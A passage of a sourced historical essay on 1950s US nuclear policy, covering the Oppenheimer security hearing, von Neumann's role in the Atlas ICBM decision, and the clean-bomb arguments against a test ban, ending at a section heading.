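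The armed services were hardly passive customers, which is a difficulty for the critics. On 8 January 1958 Bradbury sent a long letter of complaint, which Brotherhood of the Bomb quotes at length, to Alfred Starbird, who ran the AEC's weapons division. Bradbury recalled that as late as 1952 no officer would have presumed to specify a bomb's dimensions or explosive power to Los Alamos: "We told them!" Now, he wrote, his laboratory received almost nothing but instructions, whether or not it thought the work a sensible use of public money. He feared that if this went on, Los Alamos would become a bomb factory that, like a car maker, boasted every year of fantastic improvements when "only the fenders have been changed".

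Bradbury was nostalgic, and he exaggerated, because the services had been setting stockpile requirements since the 1940s. But he was describing a real loss of control at a laboratory that had more money and staff than ever. He did not blame Livermore, but competition probably contributed, because an officer who disliked Los Alamos's answer could now take his request to Livermore.

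## The Oppenheimer hearing and who kept their posts, 1954

In April 1954 the AEC opened a closed hearing in Washington on whether Robert Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. He lost it, and his work as a government adviser ended when he was fifty. Many scientists believed that the government was punishing him for opposing the hydrogen bomb. But several colleagues who had given much the same advice in 1949 and defended him at the hearing kept their posts.

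### What a clearance gave an adviser

An AEC clearance let its holder see "restricted data", a legal category that covered the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. A scientist without one could still write articles and give speeches, but could not read the reports officials were debating or attend the meetings where they debated them. Oppenheimer had described this effect in a July 1953 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case, quotes at length. Two leaders of the wartime bomb project had publicly doubted the evidence of Soviet atomic progress. Because they no longer had access to that evidence, he wrote, "their advice is unavailing, their public counsel wrong".

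By then the AEC made little use of him. He had left the GAC in 1952 and kept only a consultant's contract, which would run out on 30 June 1954. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Campbell (1954), one of the five commissioners who judged the case, noted that the AEC had consulted Oppenheimer only three times since then, for two days each time.

The clearance mattered much more than the contract. Another commissioner, Zuckert (1954), wrote in the same set of opinions that Los Alamos still sent Oppenheimer its reports on fission and thermonuclear weapons. Other agencies also relied on the AEC's clearance to consult him, and a government science committee had just written that it would need him for a study of national security. Zuckert doubted that more than a few people at the highest levels had received as much sensitive information. The AEC could shut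 him out of all this work at once by withdrawing the clearance.

### The charges

The government had known about Oppenheimer's left-wing past for years. The FBI opened a file on him in March 1941, and the AEC considered his record in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. In April 1953, however, President Eisenhower tightened the rules. Employees still had to be loyal, but their employment now also had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".

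On 7 November William Borden, who had left the Joint Committee's staff that summer, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer* (Borden, 1953) listed the many agencies whose secrets Oppenheimer could see and concluded that he was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. An AEC security official dismissed the allegations as "a rehash of old stuff", but on 3 December President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing the government of sheltering Communists, and The New York Review of Books attributes Eisenhower's response to his wish to prevent an attack by McCarthy.

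Kenneth Nichols, the general whose help Lawrence had sought in 1949 and who now managed the AEC's staff, sent the formal charges on 23 December 1953. His letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953), dealt mostly with associations from before and during the war: the Communist-front organisations Oppenheimer had joined, the party officials he knew, and the party membership of his wife and his former fiancée.

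The most damaging item concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend of Oppenheimer's who taught French at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier asked Oppenheimer, on behalf of an acquaintance, whether he would give the Soviet Union technical information. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach. He then told a security officer an invented story to protect his friend, and gave Chevalier's name only when General Leslie Groves ordered him to.

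Nichols's last set of charges concerned Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, not Communist ties. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, and continued to do so after Truman's decision to develop it. He also alleged that Oppenheimer had circulated the GAC's reports at Los Alamos to turn senior staff against the bomb, had persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and had thereby slowed its development. None of these charges involved leaking secrets, and most described an adviser trying to persuade others.

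### Strauss as accuser and judge

Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the Super in 1949, became chairman of the AEC in July 1953. According to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), he took steps towards a new investigation of Oppenheimer four days later. Strauss had already told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme. The two men had disagreed on most of the large questions since 1947. Strauss also had a personal grievance, because Oppenheimer had made fun of him in front of a congressional committee in 1949 for his fears about exporting radioactive isotopes.

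Strauss would have preferred a quiet resignation. On 21 December he and Nichols showed Oppenheimer the charges and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. Oppenheimer replied that resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve. In March the defence proposed that the AEC restore his clearance and not use him before it expired in June, but Strauss and Nichols refused. Zuckert later defended the refusal, arguing that other agencies would have kept asking for Oppenheimer, so the commission would only have postponed the question.

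Once a hearing was unavoidable, Strauss set out to win it. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* reports that he picked the three members of the board largely because they seemed likely to vote his way, and that he recruited a combative trial lawyer, Roger Robb, to present the case. The FBI tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers. In the first half of 1954 its liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb, who therefore knew what the defence was planning. Before the hearing, the board spent a week reading the files with Robb, without Oppenheimer's lawyers present.

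Campbell thought the proceedings had been entirely fair. He pointed out that the defence had discussed clearance for its lawyers in January but did not submit the papers until 26 March. This criticism is reasonable, but Robb had received his clearance in eight days, and quicker paperwork would not have stopped the wiretaps. Campbell probably meant what he wrote, since the other commissioners knew very little of what Strauss was doing.

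### The verdicts

The board sat from 12 April to 6 May under Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the army. It heard forty witnesses and voted two to one against Oppenheimer. The commission then voted four to one against him and announced the result on 29 June, the day before his contract ran out.

| Who | Vote on clearance | Main stated ground | View of his hydrogen bomb advice |
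|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Thomas Morgan (board) | Against | Conduct inconsistent with security interests | His attitude had affected national security |
| Ward Evans (board) | For | Dissented from the majority | He had not hindered the bomb |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell (AEC) | Against | Defects of character and Communist associations | Not a factor |
| Thomas Murray (AEC) | Against | Disobedience to security rules | Mistaken, but no ground for denial |
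| Henry Smyth (AEC) | For | He had never revealed a secret | The evidence did not support the charges |

Gray and Morgan found that Oppenheimer was loyal, had "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets", and had not openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision. Yet they held that the work would have gone faster with his enthusiastic support. Time's *The Atom* quotes their concern that he had exercised "highly persuasive influence" in matters that went beyond technical judgment and did not necessarily protect the country's "strongest offensive military interests". His support for small battlefield weapons and better air defences had annoyed the Air Force, and the board came close to treating such advice as a security problem in itself.

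The Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion (1954) dropped that argument. It relied instead on "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character, giving six examples of false or contradictory statements, and on his continued friendship with Chevalier, whom he had visited in Paris the previous December. It stated that neither the commission nor the board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate, which is hard to reconcile with what the board wrote.

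One of the six examples came from that debate. Oppenheimer had not told the AEC about the letter in which Seaborg leaned towards the Super. Smyth (1954) replied in his dissent that Seaborg had not objected to the report afterwards, and that Oppenheimer had left the letter in the files he turned over to the commission.

Murray (1954) agreed that Oppenheimer should lose his clearance but gave his own reasons. He argued that the government could demand a citizen's service but "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm". He still called Oppenheimer disloyal, because he defined loyalty for people in secret work as exact obedience to the security rules, including those about whom they could see. Smyth thought the only question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets, and eleven years of surveillance, aided by "powerful personal enemies", had found no case of it. He considered the Chevalier episode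 inexcusable but the rest of the evidence thin.

Scientists' protests may have encouraged the commission to change its grounds. On 12 June, before the commission voted, Hans Bethe, president of the American Physical Society, released a statement for the society's council. The statement, which the American Institute of Physics reprinted in July, warned that advisers who feared such charges would give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". But Murray, at least, seems to have objected to the enthusiasm charge on principle.

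On 16 December 2022, Secretary Jennifer Granholm of the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's laboratories, vacated the 1954 decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) called the hearing "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and said that more evidence of its bias and unfairness had since come to light. Her order found the breaches serious enough to affect the fairness of the proceeding, but did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

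### Teller's testimony

Edward Teller testified for the AEC on 28 April, and *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* records his answers. Asked whether he meant to suggest that Oppenheimer was disloyal, Teller said he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal and would believe it until he saw conclusive proof of the opposite. Asked whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, he said many of Oppenheimer's actions had seemed to him confused and complicated, and he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray pressed him later, he said it would be better, on grounds of wisdom and judgment, not to grant the clearance.

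In *Testifying and the repercussions*, an interview from late in his life, Teller said that he regretted part of this, though he did not think he could have said less under oath. He also claimed that he had intended to support the clearance until Robb showed him some of Oppenheimer's testimony just before he went in. This may be true, but Teller's memory of the day was imperfect. He recalled Oppenheimer's lawyer drawing out the damaging answer in cross-examination, but it was Robb, the lawyer for Teller's own side, who had asked the question.

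Teller's testimony probably did not change the result. None of the commissioners' opinions mentions him, and the majority based its case on Oppenheimer's own admissions. But testifying badly damaged Teller's friendships. The witnesses had expected their testimony to stay confidential, but the AEC published the whole transcript in mid-June. Most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos had publicly supported Oppenheimer. When Teller visited that summer, Robert Christy, an old friend from the wartime laboratory, refused to shake his hand, and many other physicists avoided him for years.

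Officials did not share this view of Teller. He joined the GAC in 1956 and became director of Livermore in 1958. His testimony had little to do with these appointments, because the Air Force and the Joint Committee were already promoting his ideas before the hearing. The quarrel with his colleagues may have made him more dependent on these supporters.

### Who kept their posts

The witnesses offer a test of whether the government was punishing restraint as such. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* lists 32 for Oppenheimer and eight for the AEC. Five of the eight were scientists who had favoured the Super or a second laboratory: Teller, Luis Alvarez, Wendell Latimer, David Griggs and the chemist Kenneth Pitzer. Lawrence sent an affidavit. Oppenheimer's witnesses included Enrico Fermi, two former chairmen of the AEC, the director of Los Alamos and several past and present members of the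 GAC.

The Eisenhower administration kept three opponents of the hydrogen bomb in government roles after they testified at the hearing, so it was probably not trying to purge everyone who had opposed the weapon. Isidor Rabi, who had signed the annex that called the Super an evil thing, testified for Oppenheimer and remained chairman of the GAC. Bethe, who had refused to work on the weapon until Teller and Ulam found a promising design, also testified for Oppenheimer, attacked the board in public, and remained a consultant. James Conant, who had opposed the Super as a member of the GAC, returned from his post as high commissioner in Germany to testify, and Eisenhower made him ambassador there the next year.

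John von Neumann's case is weaker evidence. He testified for Oppenheimer and Eisenhower still named him to the AEC that October, which shows that a scientist could defend Oppenheimer and rise. But von Neumann had supported the hydrogen bomb throughout, so his appointment is little evidence of how the government treated people who wanted fewer weapons.

Oppenheimer's past alone cannot explain why he lost his clearance. The AEC had most of the same information in 1947, when Strauss was already a commissioner, and it left Oppenheimer's clearance in place. Defenders of the verdict can answer that the rules were stricter by 1954 and that Oppenheimer had since admitted under oath to lying about Chevalier. Both points are true, but he made the admission at the hearing itself, so it cannot explain why the hearing was held.

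Oppenheimer's prominence strongly influenced that decision. A State Department panel he led had urged more candour with the public about the arms race. Eisenhower read its report early in 1953 and liked it, which alarmed Strauss. The government might simply have stopped consulting an obscure scientist with the same file, but Zuckert argued that Oppenheimer's unique standing made a formal ruling necessary.

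Strauss's enmity also mattered, since he chose the board and the prosecutor and then cast one of the votes. That enmity is hard to separate from Oppenheimer's advice, because much of their quarrel was about policy. Most likely, Oppenheimer's advice made powerful people want him gone, and his past and his lies about Chevalier enabled them to remove him. Rabi and Conant had given similar advice but had no comparable record for an opponent to use.

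The witnesses' careers do not show how freely they spoke afterwards, and some advisers with less standing may well have become more careful. GAC members did not appear intimidated. After the verdict, several told Strauss that the case had badly damaged morale in the AEC's laboratories. Von Neumann, then a member, told him that the commission needed to make clear which associations it would hold against people.

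## John von Neumann and the missile programme, 1953–1957

John von Neumann gained access to more secret information in 1954, as Oppenheimer was losing his. In February he advised the Air Force to speed up development of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead between continents, and the Air Force agreed within weeks. Unlike Lawrence and Teller, von Neumann had not asked for a laboratory, and in October President Eisenhower named him to the AEC.

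### From mathematics to the Air Force

Von Neumann grew up in Budapest, moved to Princeton in 1930 and made his name in pure mathematics, quantum theory and game theory. Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954), a notice of his appointment, dates his work as a Los Alamos consultant from 1943. He helped the laboratory work out how to compress a ball of plutonium evenly with conventional explosives. The calculations were too long to do by hand, which led him to design computers. After the war he built one at Princeton that the hydrogen bomb designers used.

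Government agencies wanted von Neumann's help with hard calculations. By 1953 he sat on both the GAC and the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, so he was one of the few people who knew both what the weapon designers expected to build and what the Air Force hoped to carry. The two roles soon overlapped. He had already advised the Air Force to build a thermonuclear missile when the GAC went to New Mexico for briefings in July 1954. The index to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes Forty-first Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1954) lists a briefing on "Possible Thermonuclear Missiles".

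At his Senate confirmation hearing in March 1955, von Neumann said he had violently opposed Marxism for as long as he could remember, and especially since Hungary's few months of Communist rule in 1919. He also called himself more militaristic than most people.

Von Neumann's best-known remark is about preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. He said that if someone proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask "why not today?" The journalist Clay Blair, who had co-written the 1954 book attacking Los Alamos, dated the remark to 1950 but printed it in *Life* only after von Neumann died. It is probably a fair report of what von Neumann said in conversation. His advice on missiles was more conventional and dealt with what the United States should build before the Soviet Union did.

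### What the hydrogen bomb did for the missile

The Air Force had been studying a long-range rocket called Atlas since January 1951, when it hired the aircraft company Convair. According to Neufeld (1990), the Air Force's official history of its ballistic missiles, Atlas was originally required to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target half the time (the circular error probable). No guidance system of the time could achieve that accuracy, and the rocket would have been enormous. The Air Staff, which ran the service from Washington, kept the project small and spent far more on bombers.

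The Mike test of November 1952 suggested a solution, although the device itself was far too heavy for any rocket. In March 1953 von Neumann and Teller told a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board in Alabama that by 1960 a hydrogen bomb could weigh less than a ton and yield a megaton, equivalent to a million tons of TNT. Colonel Bernard Schriever was there to discuss a proposed bomber. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, recounts that Schriever saw at once what such a bomb would mean for a rocket, and went to Princeton in May to make sure he had understood. Twelve days later Trevor Gardner, the new research assistant to the secretary of the Air Force, made the same trip.

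A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket, and a more powerful one can land farther from its target and still destroy it. A blast spreads its energy through a roughly spherical volume, so the radius of destruction grows with about the cube root of the yield, and doubling the radius takes about eight times the energy. A one-megaton bomb has about 50 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, which was about 20 kilotons, so its radius of destruction is about 3.7 times as large.

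If a 20-kiloton warhead wrecks ordinary buildings out to one mile, a one-megaton warhead wrecks them out to 3.7 miles. When a missile's misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, its chance of landing within a distance R of the target is 1 − (½)^(R²/C²), where C is the circular error probable. A missile with a circular error probable of three nautical miles therefore has about a 6% chance of wrecking a building at the aiming point with the smaller warhead, and about a 55% chance with the larger one.

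The cube root explains only part of the relaxation that followed. Multiplying 1,500 feet by 3.7 gives about 5,500 feet, or just under one nautical mile, but von Neumann's committee settled on two or three nautical miles. The old requirement had evidently been stricter than an attack on a city needed. On the same assumptions, a missile that met it would almost always have wrecked its building, even with the 20-kiloton warhead. The Air Force could have eased the requirement somewhat before the hydrogen bomb existed.

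### Gardner's committee

Gardner was 37 and had run an electronics firm in California. Neufeld quotes a description of him as "sharp, abrupt, irascible, cold, unpleasant, and a bastard", and senior officers disliked taking orders from him. He had called publicly for a stronger missile programme in March 1953, before he spoke to von Neumann. That summer he worried that the Soviet Union might be ahead, and in August the Soviets tested a device with thermonuclear fuel.

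The secretary of defense had ordered a review of all the services' missiles to save money. Gardner ran the review and used it to propose a separate committee on long-range missiles. The Air Staff wanted the Scientific Advisory Board to do the work instead. *In War and Peace*, Stever's (2002) memoir of advising the Air Force, says that Gardner deliberately put the committee beyond the Air Force's control and picked its members himself. Gardner later said he had hoped the members could influence the sceptics.

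The Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, code-named Teapot, began work in October 1953 with von Neumann as chairman and ten other members. Charles Lauritsen, Clark Millikan and Louis Dunn came from the California Institute of Technology, George Kistiakowsky from Harvard, and Jerome Wiesner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hendrik Bode worked at Bell Laboratories, Lawrence Hyland at Bendix Aviation and Allen Puckett at Hughes Aircraft. Not all of them were weapons advocates in Teller's sense. Kistiakowsky and Wiesner later became presidential science advisers and worked for limits on nuclear testing.

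The other two members were Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, engineers who had just left Hughes to found the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation. Gardner hired their company as the committee's technical staff, so the two men sat on the committee while their firm worked for it. He had passed over RAND, MIT and the California Institute of Technology because they were too close to the Air Force.

The committee compared Atlas with two winged missiles already under development, the slow, jet-powered Snark and the faster Navaho. Millikan led the study of Snark, Hyland the study of Navaho, and von Neumann the study of Atlas. Hyland recalled that von Neumann summed up "in a masterly fashion" and persuaded the others that Atlas had the best prospects.

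### The findings of February 1954

The committee reported to Gardner on 10 February 1954. The figures below come from Gainor and Cleary's *The 6555th*, a history of the Air Force's missile-testing unit.

| | Atlas as planned in 1953 | Atlas after the committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead weight | 3,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds |
| Circular error allowed | 1,500 feet | 2–3 nautical miles, later 5 miles |
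| Weight of missile | 450,000 pounds | 240,000 pounds |
| Engines | Five | Three |

The last relaxation came after the AEC predicted that it could make a one-megaton warhead light enough for the smaller missile.

The committee praised Convair's engineering but doubted the company could run such a large project. It called for a "radical reorganization" under a new agency that would spend up to a year planning before committing to a design. Gainor reports that the members expected a usable weapon in six to eight years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964) gives five to six. The first Atlas missiles went on duty in September 1959, about five and a half years later.

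RAND reached much the same technical conclusions in a report by the physicist Bruno Augenstein, dated two days earlier. Augenstein also halved the warhead's weight, relaxed the accuracy requirement (though only to 3,000 feet, by Gainor's account) and predicted a working missile before 1960. He warned that losing the race for the ICBM would be "catastrophic", according to the National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program*. The two studies were not entirely independent, although *The American ICBM Program* treats them as such. Augenstein had briefed von Neumann's committee on his findings in December, and both groups relied on the same forecasts of what the bomb designers could do.

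Nobody had yet tested a light hydrogen bomb when the two groups reported. The first test, Bravo, took place in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb used solid fuel, so it needed none of Mike's refrigeration equipment, and it was nearly three times as powerful as its designers had predicted. For the previous year Gardner and Schriever had depended on von Neumann's judgement that such a bomb would work, which few officers could have checked for themselves.

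Atlas also depended on work that did not involve von Neumann. A warhead re-enters the atmosphere so fast that friction with the air would melt a slender nose cone. In 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, found that a blunt nose would push a shock wave ahead of it and leave most of the heat in the air. Gainor thinks historians have given Allen too little credit.

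### From advice to national priority

On 11 March Gardner sent the Air Force his plan, which would cost about $1.5 billion over five years. The top commanders endorsed it that month, partly because they feared that the Army would take over long-range missiles if they refused. On 14 May General Thomas White gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority. In July the Air Force set up a new office under Schriever, by then a general. Its staff moved into a former school near Los Angeles and wore civilian clothes to avoid attracting attention. Von Neumann's committee became a standing advisory body on Atlas, and he remained its chairman.

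That autumn the Air Force gave Ramo-Wooldridge the technical direction of the whole programme. The company's founders had helped write the recommendation for new management, and their company now provided much of that management. The Air Force barred it from making missile parts, but the aircraft manufacturers still resented the arrangement. Schriever answered them in February 1955 with a ten-page memorandum, arguing that they really wanted to escape close supervision and get rid of a competitor. Ramo-Wooldridge and the manufacturers both had money at stake. RAND, which did not stand to win the contract, had given technical advice similar to the committee's, so the arrangement does not show that the committee's advice was wrong.

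The Air Force's priority did not bind the Defense Department or the White House, where Atlas still had to compete for money and approvals. Atlas gained support from a panel on the danger of surprise attack, which Eisenhower had set up under James Killian, the president of MIT. Stever gives Gardner part of the credit for the panel's existence. By Stever's summary, the panel reported in February 1955 that American bombers were vulnerable on the ground and that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing long-range weapons. It urged the National Security Council to make the ICBM a national effort of the highest priority.

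Gardner, Schriever and von Neumann briefed Eisenhower at the White House in July 1955, and on 13 September the president gave the ICBM top national priority. In November the Defense Department cut the number of offices that had to review a missile decision from 42 to 10. The Air Force had begun a second ICBM, Titan, in case Atlas failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces Titan's origins to the von Neumann committee's reports as well.

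The missile programme had top priority, but its budget was still limited. In 1956 Donald Quarles, then secretary of the Air Force, made Schriever cut his request for the 1958 budget year by a fifth, to $1.335 billion, and give up 40 of the planned Atlas missiles. In August 1957 Eisenhower approved a lower priority for Titan and less overtime for contractors. He reversed course only after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik that October.

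General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the strategic bombers, remained doubtful throughout. He called a reliable, accurate ICBM "the ultimate weapon" but expected the early ones to do little more than help his bombers get through. His doubts were partly justified because Atlas was slow to fuel and hard to keep ready. LeMay later supported Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could launch at once.

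### At the Atomic Energy Commission

Von Neumann's support for Oppenheimer did not keep him off the AEC. Senators discussed it at his confirmation hearing, and the committee then backed him unanimously, as The New York Times' *Dr. von Neumann Backed for A.E.C.* (1955) reported. He filled the seat of Eugene Zuckert, who had voted against Oppenheimer.

Von Neumann left little mark on the Atomic Energy Commission's policy. In November 1955, *Statement by Commissioners Strauss, Libby, von Neumann and Vance* answered a speech about secrecy by their fellow commissioner Thomas Murray. The four said that they agreed with Murray and had already been releasing non-military information. By then von Neumann was seriously ill with cancer, which doctors had found that summer. He died on 8 February 1957, aged 53.

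Von Neumann's influence on missiles had come from his committees, and he kept up his committee work after joining the AEC. In late March 1955 he was still leading the Air Force's panel on nuclear weapons, which met with Stever's group on missile defence and again pressed for faster work on the ICBM. Officials sought his advice until he was too ill to give it. Strauss later described a meeting at Walter Reed hospital where the secretary of defense, the service secretaries and the military chiefs sat around his bed.

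### Did he change the policy?

Gardner wanted a missile before he met von Neumann, and he chose him as chairman knowing he would say that one was possible. Neil Sheehan, Schriever's biographer, concludes that Gardner essentially wanted eminent scientists to validate the ICBM, and that he got this and a great deal more. Another group of Air Force advisers, under Millikan, had already suggested the main idea in December 1952, which was to relax the accuracy requirement for Atlas because of progress in nuclear weapons, but the Air Staff did not speed up the project. The same advice succeeded fourteen months later, when it came from the more famous von Neumann and had Gardner's determined support.

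Historians disagree about whether the change of administration or the lighter hydrogen bomb mattered more. Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the Air Force resisted missiles because it preferred bombers, and that only a new administration overcame this resistance. Gainor replies that missiles made little military sense until the hydrogen bomb became light. He ranks von Neumann above Gardner or Quarles because von Neumann had persuaded both Gardner and Schriever of what the new bomb made possible.

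Gainor is right that the technology mattered most, but this weakens the case for von Neumann's importance as well as Gardner's. The Soviet government made the same choice at nearly the same time without either man, approving its own ICBM, the R-7, on 20 May 1954. Its test of August 1953 had shown its leaders what thermonuclear weapons might do. The United States would almost certainly have built an ICBM during the 1950s whoever had advised it. Von Neumann probably brought the decision forward, perhaps by a year or two, because he could give forecasts that officers who distrusted Gardner would accept.

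Von Neumann had a clearer effect on the kind of missile the United States built. He correctly forecast a lighter hydrogen warhead, and Atlas shrank by nearly half. When Soviet leaders asked the physicist Andrei Sakharov how much such a warhead would weigh, he relied on a design that later failed and said five or six tons. Sergei Korolev, the chief rocket designer, had to enlarge the R-7 to carry it. The larger rocket was superb for launching satellites, but it needed such huge launch pads that the Soviet Union built only six.

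### What the Soviet Union had

The committee justified its call for speed mainly by the Soviet threat. Its members wrote that they had too little intelligence to make a positive estimate, but that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out". The first draft, which reflected von Neumann's views, had been more alarming, and his colleagues insisted on toning it down. He then added a personal statement of his "grave concern".

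Gainor, who could draw on post-Cold War research in Russian sources, shows that the Soviet ICBM did not yet have official approval when the committee reported. American intelligence had also credited the Soviet Union with a rocket engine twice as powerful as any American one, when Soviet designers were having more trouble with large engines than the Americans were. Some later histories, however, treat the Soviet lead as a fact. Cleary writes that the Soviets were "clearly ahead" in heavy ballistic missiles by this time.

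The Soviet R-7 made its first successful long flight in August 1957, four months before the first successful Atlas launch and a year before Atlas covered its full range. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American satellite photographs began to disprove it in August 1960. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had 179 warheads on ICBMs and the Soviet Union had about 20.

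Judging by these numbers, von Neumann overestimated the danger, but he was not necessarily wrong to hurry. The Soviet total was low partly because of Sakharov's mistake, which nobody in Washington could have known about, and American intelligence would have given little warning of a better missile. In March 1957, five months before the R-7's successful flight, the CIA still had "no direct evidence" that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, though it assumed so. In 1954 there was a good case for starting quickly and keeping the option of a large force. The case for building one was weaker by late 1960, when the photographs were coming in, but by then the Air Force had two ICBMs in production and a third on the way.

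## The clean bomb and the campaign against a test ban, 1956–1958

The warheads for Atlas and Polaris needed test explosions, and by 1957 American diplomats were in London discussing whether to stop them. On 24 June 1957, Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, a senior physicist at Livermore, told President Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce hydrogen bombs with almost no radioactive fallout. Eisenhower repeated the claim to reporters two days later, and many people concluded that he was losing interest in a test ban. But his offer to the Soviet Union still stood, and a year later his administration cancelled the planned demonstration of a clean bomb to the world.

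### Why a ban was under discussion

The Bravo test of March 1954 scattered radioactive coral over inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died that September. In *Hardtack I*, a short history from Los Alamos, Meade (2022) credits Bravo with making fallout an international concern.

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and the administration found scientists to answer him. Sixteen days before the election, the White House released a *Memorandum for the President* (Strauss, 1956), with a statement on testing that a "distinguished and representative group of American scientists" had endorsed. Eisenhower said publicly that testing at the current rate did not endanger anyone's health. But *Brotherhood of the Bomb* reports that in August 1956 he privately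 told Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, that he thought the United States could accept a ban.

Public worry about fallout continued after the election. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor, appealed for an end to tests, and in June the chemist Linus Pauling published a petition from scientists. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1957) scheduled eight days of open hearings on fallout for late May and early June.

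Defenders of testing replied that the doses were tiny. *Facts Associated with the Continuance of the Nuclear Weapons Testing Program* (1957) put the average whole-body dose from fallout at 0.3 milliroentgens a year, compared with 35 from cosmic rays at sea level and 40 from a watch with a luminous dial. It estimated that further testing would raise the fallout dose to between 0.6 and 16 milliroentgens a year. These worldwide averages did not describe the dose to people downwind of a test or the strontium 90 that collected in children's bones.

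Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, had been negotiating in a United Nations subcommittee in London since March. On 25 May Eisenhower gave him new guidelines, under which the United States would temporarily suspend tests if there was enough inspection to catch cheating and both sides agreed to stop making bomb material at some later date. Lawrence had helped prepare this policy as head of a task force on inspection for Stassen.

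### Where fallout comes from

Fission splits a heavy nucleus into two lighter ones, which are usually radioactive. These products include iodine 131, strontium 90 and caesium 137. Their quantity depends only on the amount of fission, with each kiloton leaving about two ounces. If the bomb goes off near the ground, the fireball sucks up soil, the products condense on it, and the heavier grains fall within hours. An explosion of more than about a megaton also lifts fine debris into the stratosphere, and this debris settles over much of the world for months or years.

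Fusion mainly produces helium and neutrons, so a bomb that ran on fusion alone would leave no fission products. But in a standard hydrogen bomb of the 1950s, designers wrapped the fusion fuel in uranium, which the fast neutrons from fusion then split. This fission often supplied half or more of the total energy. To make a clean bomb, they replaced the uranium with a material that would not split, such as lead, and the weapon lost much of its yield. A 1954 Los Alamos study estimated that a clean version of one hydrogen bomb would lose two-thirds to three-quarters of its power. It would also still need a fission primary.

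A bomb that was "96% clean" got 4% of its yield from fission. For a one-megaton weapon, that is 40 kilotons of fission.

| Weapon | Total yield | Share from fission | Yield from fission | Multiple of Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb | 15 kilotons | 100% | 15 kilotons | 1 |
| Standard hydrogen bomb, half fission | 1 megaton | 50% | 500 kilotons | 33 |
| 96% clean bomb | 1 megaton | 4% | 40 kilotons | 2.7 |
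| 96% clean bomb | 10 megatons | 4% | 400 kilotons | 27 |

The one-megaton clean bomb makes less than a tenth as much fission product as the standard one-megaton bomb, but still nearly three times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. A ten-megaton clean bomb makes almost as much as the standard one-megaton bomb.

Eisenhower himself misread the percentage. On 3 July he told reporters that a 96% clean bomb had only 4% of the fallout of "the original bomb". *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957), a note of his preparation for a later press conference, records that he telephoned Strauss on 17 July to clear up the point and learned that the figure referred to the bomb's own yield. If half the original bomb's yield came from fission, a clean bomb of the same yield would make 8% as many fission products, twice the share Eisenhower had given.

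Large bombs were easier to make clean than small ones because the primary supplies a smaller share of a large bomb's yield. A ten-kiloton primary, for example, would supply 1% of a one-megaton explosion but 10% of a 100-kiloton one. The small battlefield weapons that armies might use near friendly towns were therefore the hardest to make clean.

The percentage also left out the neutrons. Fusion releases many high-energy neutrons, which make the soil, water and air around the explosion radioactive. In air they turn nitrogen into carbon 14, which lasts for thousands of years. A Livermore designer told Gregg Herken, who wrote *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, that the neutrons would "activate everything in sight". One remedy was to surround the bomb with boron 10, which absorbs neutrons. But boron captures slow neutrons best, so the designers had to slow them first with a material rich in hydrogen,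 such as polyethylene. The designer said this brought back the original problem, because it produced radioactive carbon in the explosion.

### Forty minutes at the White House

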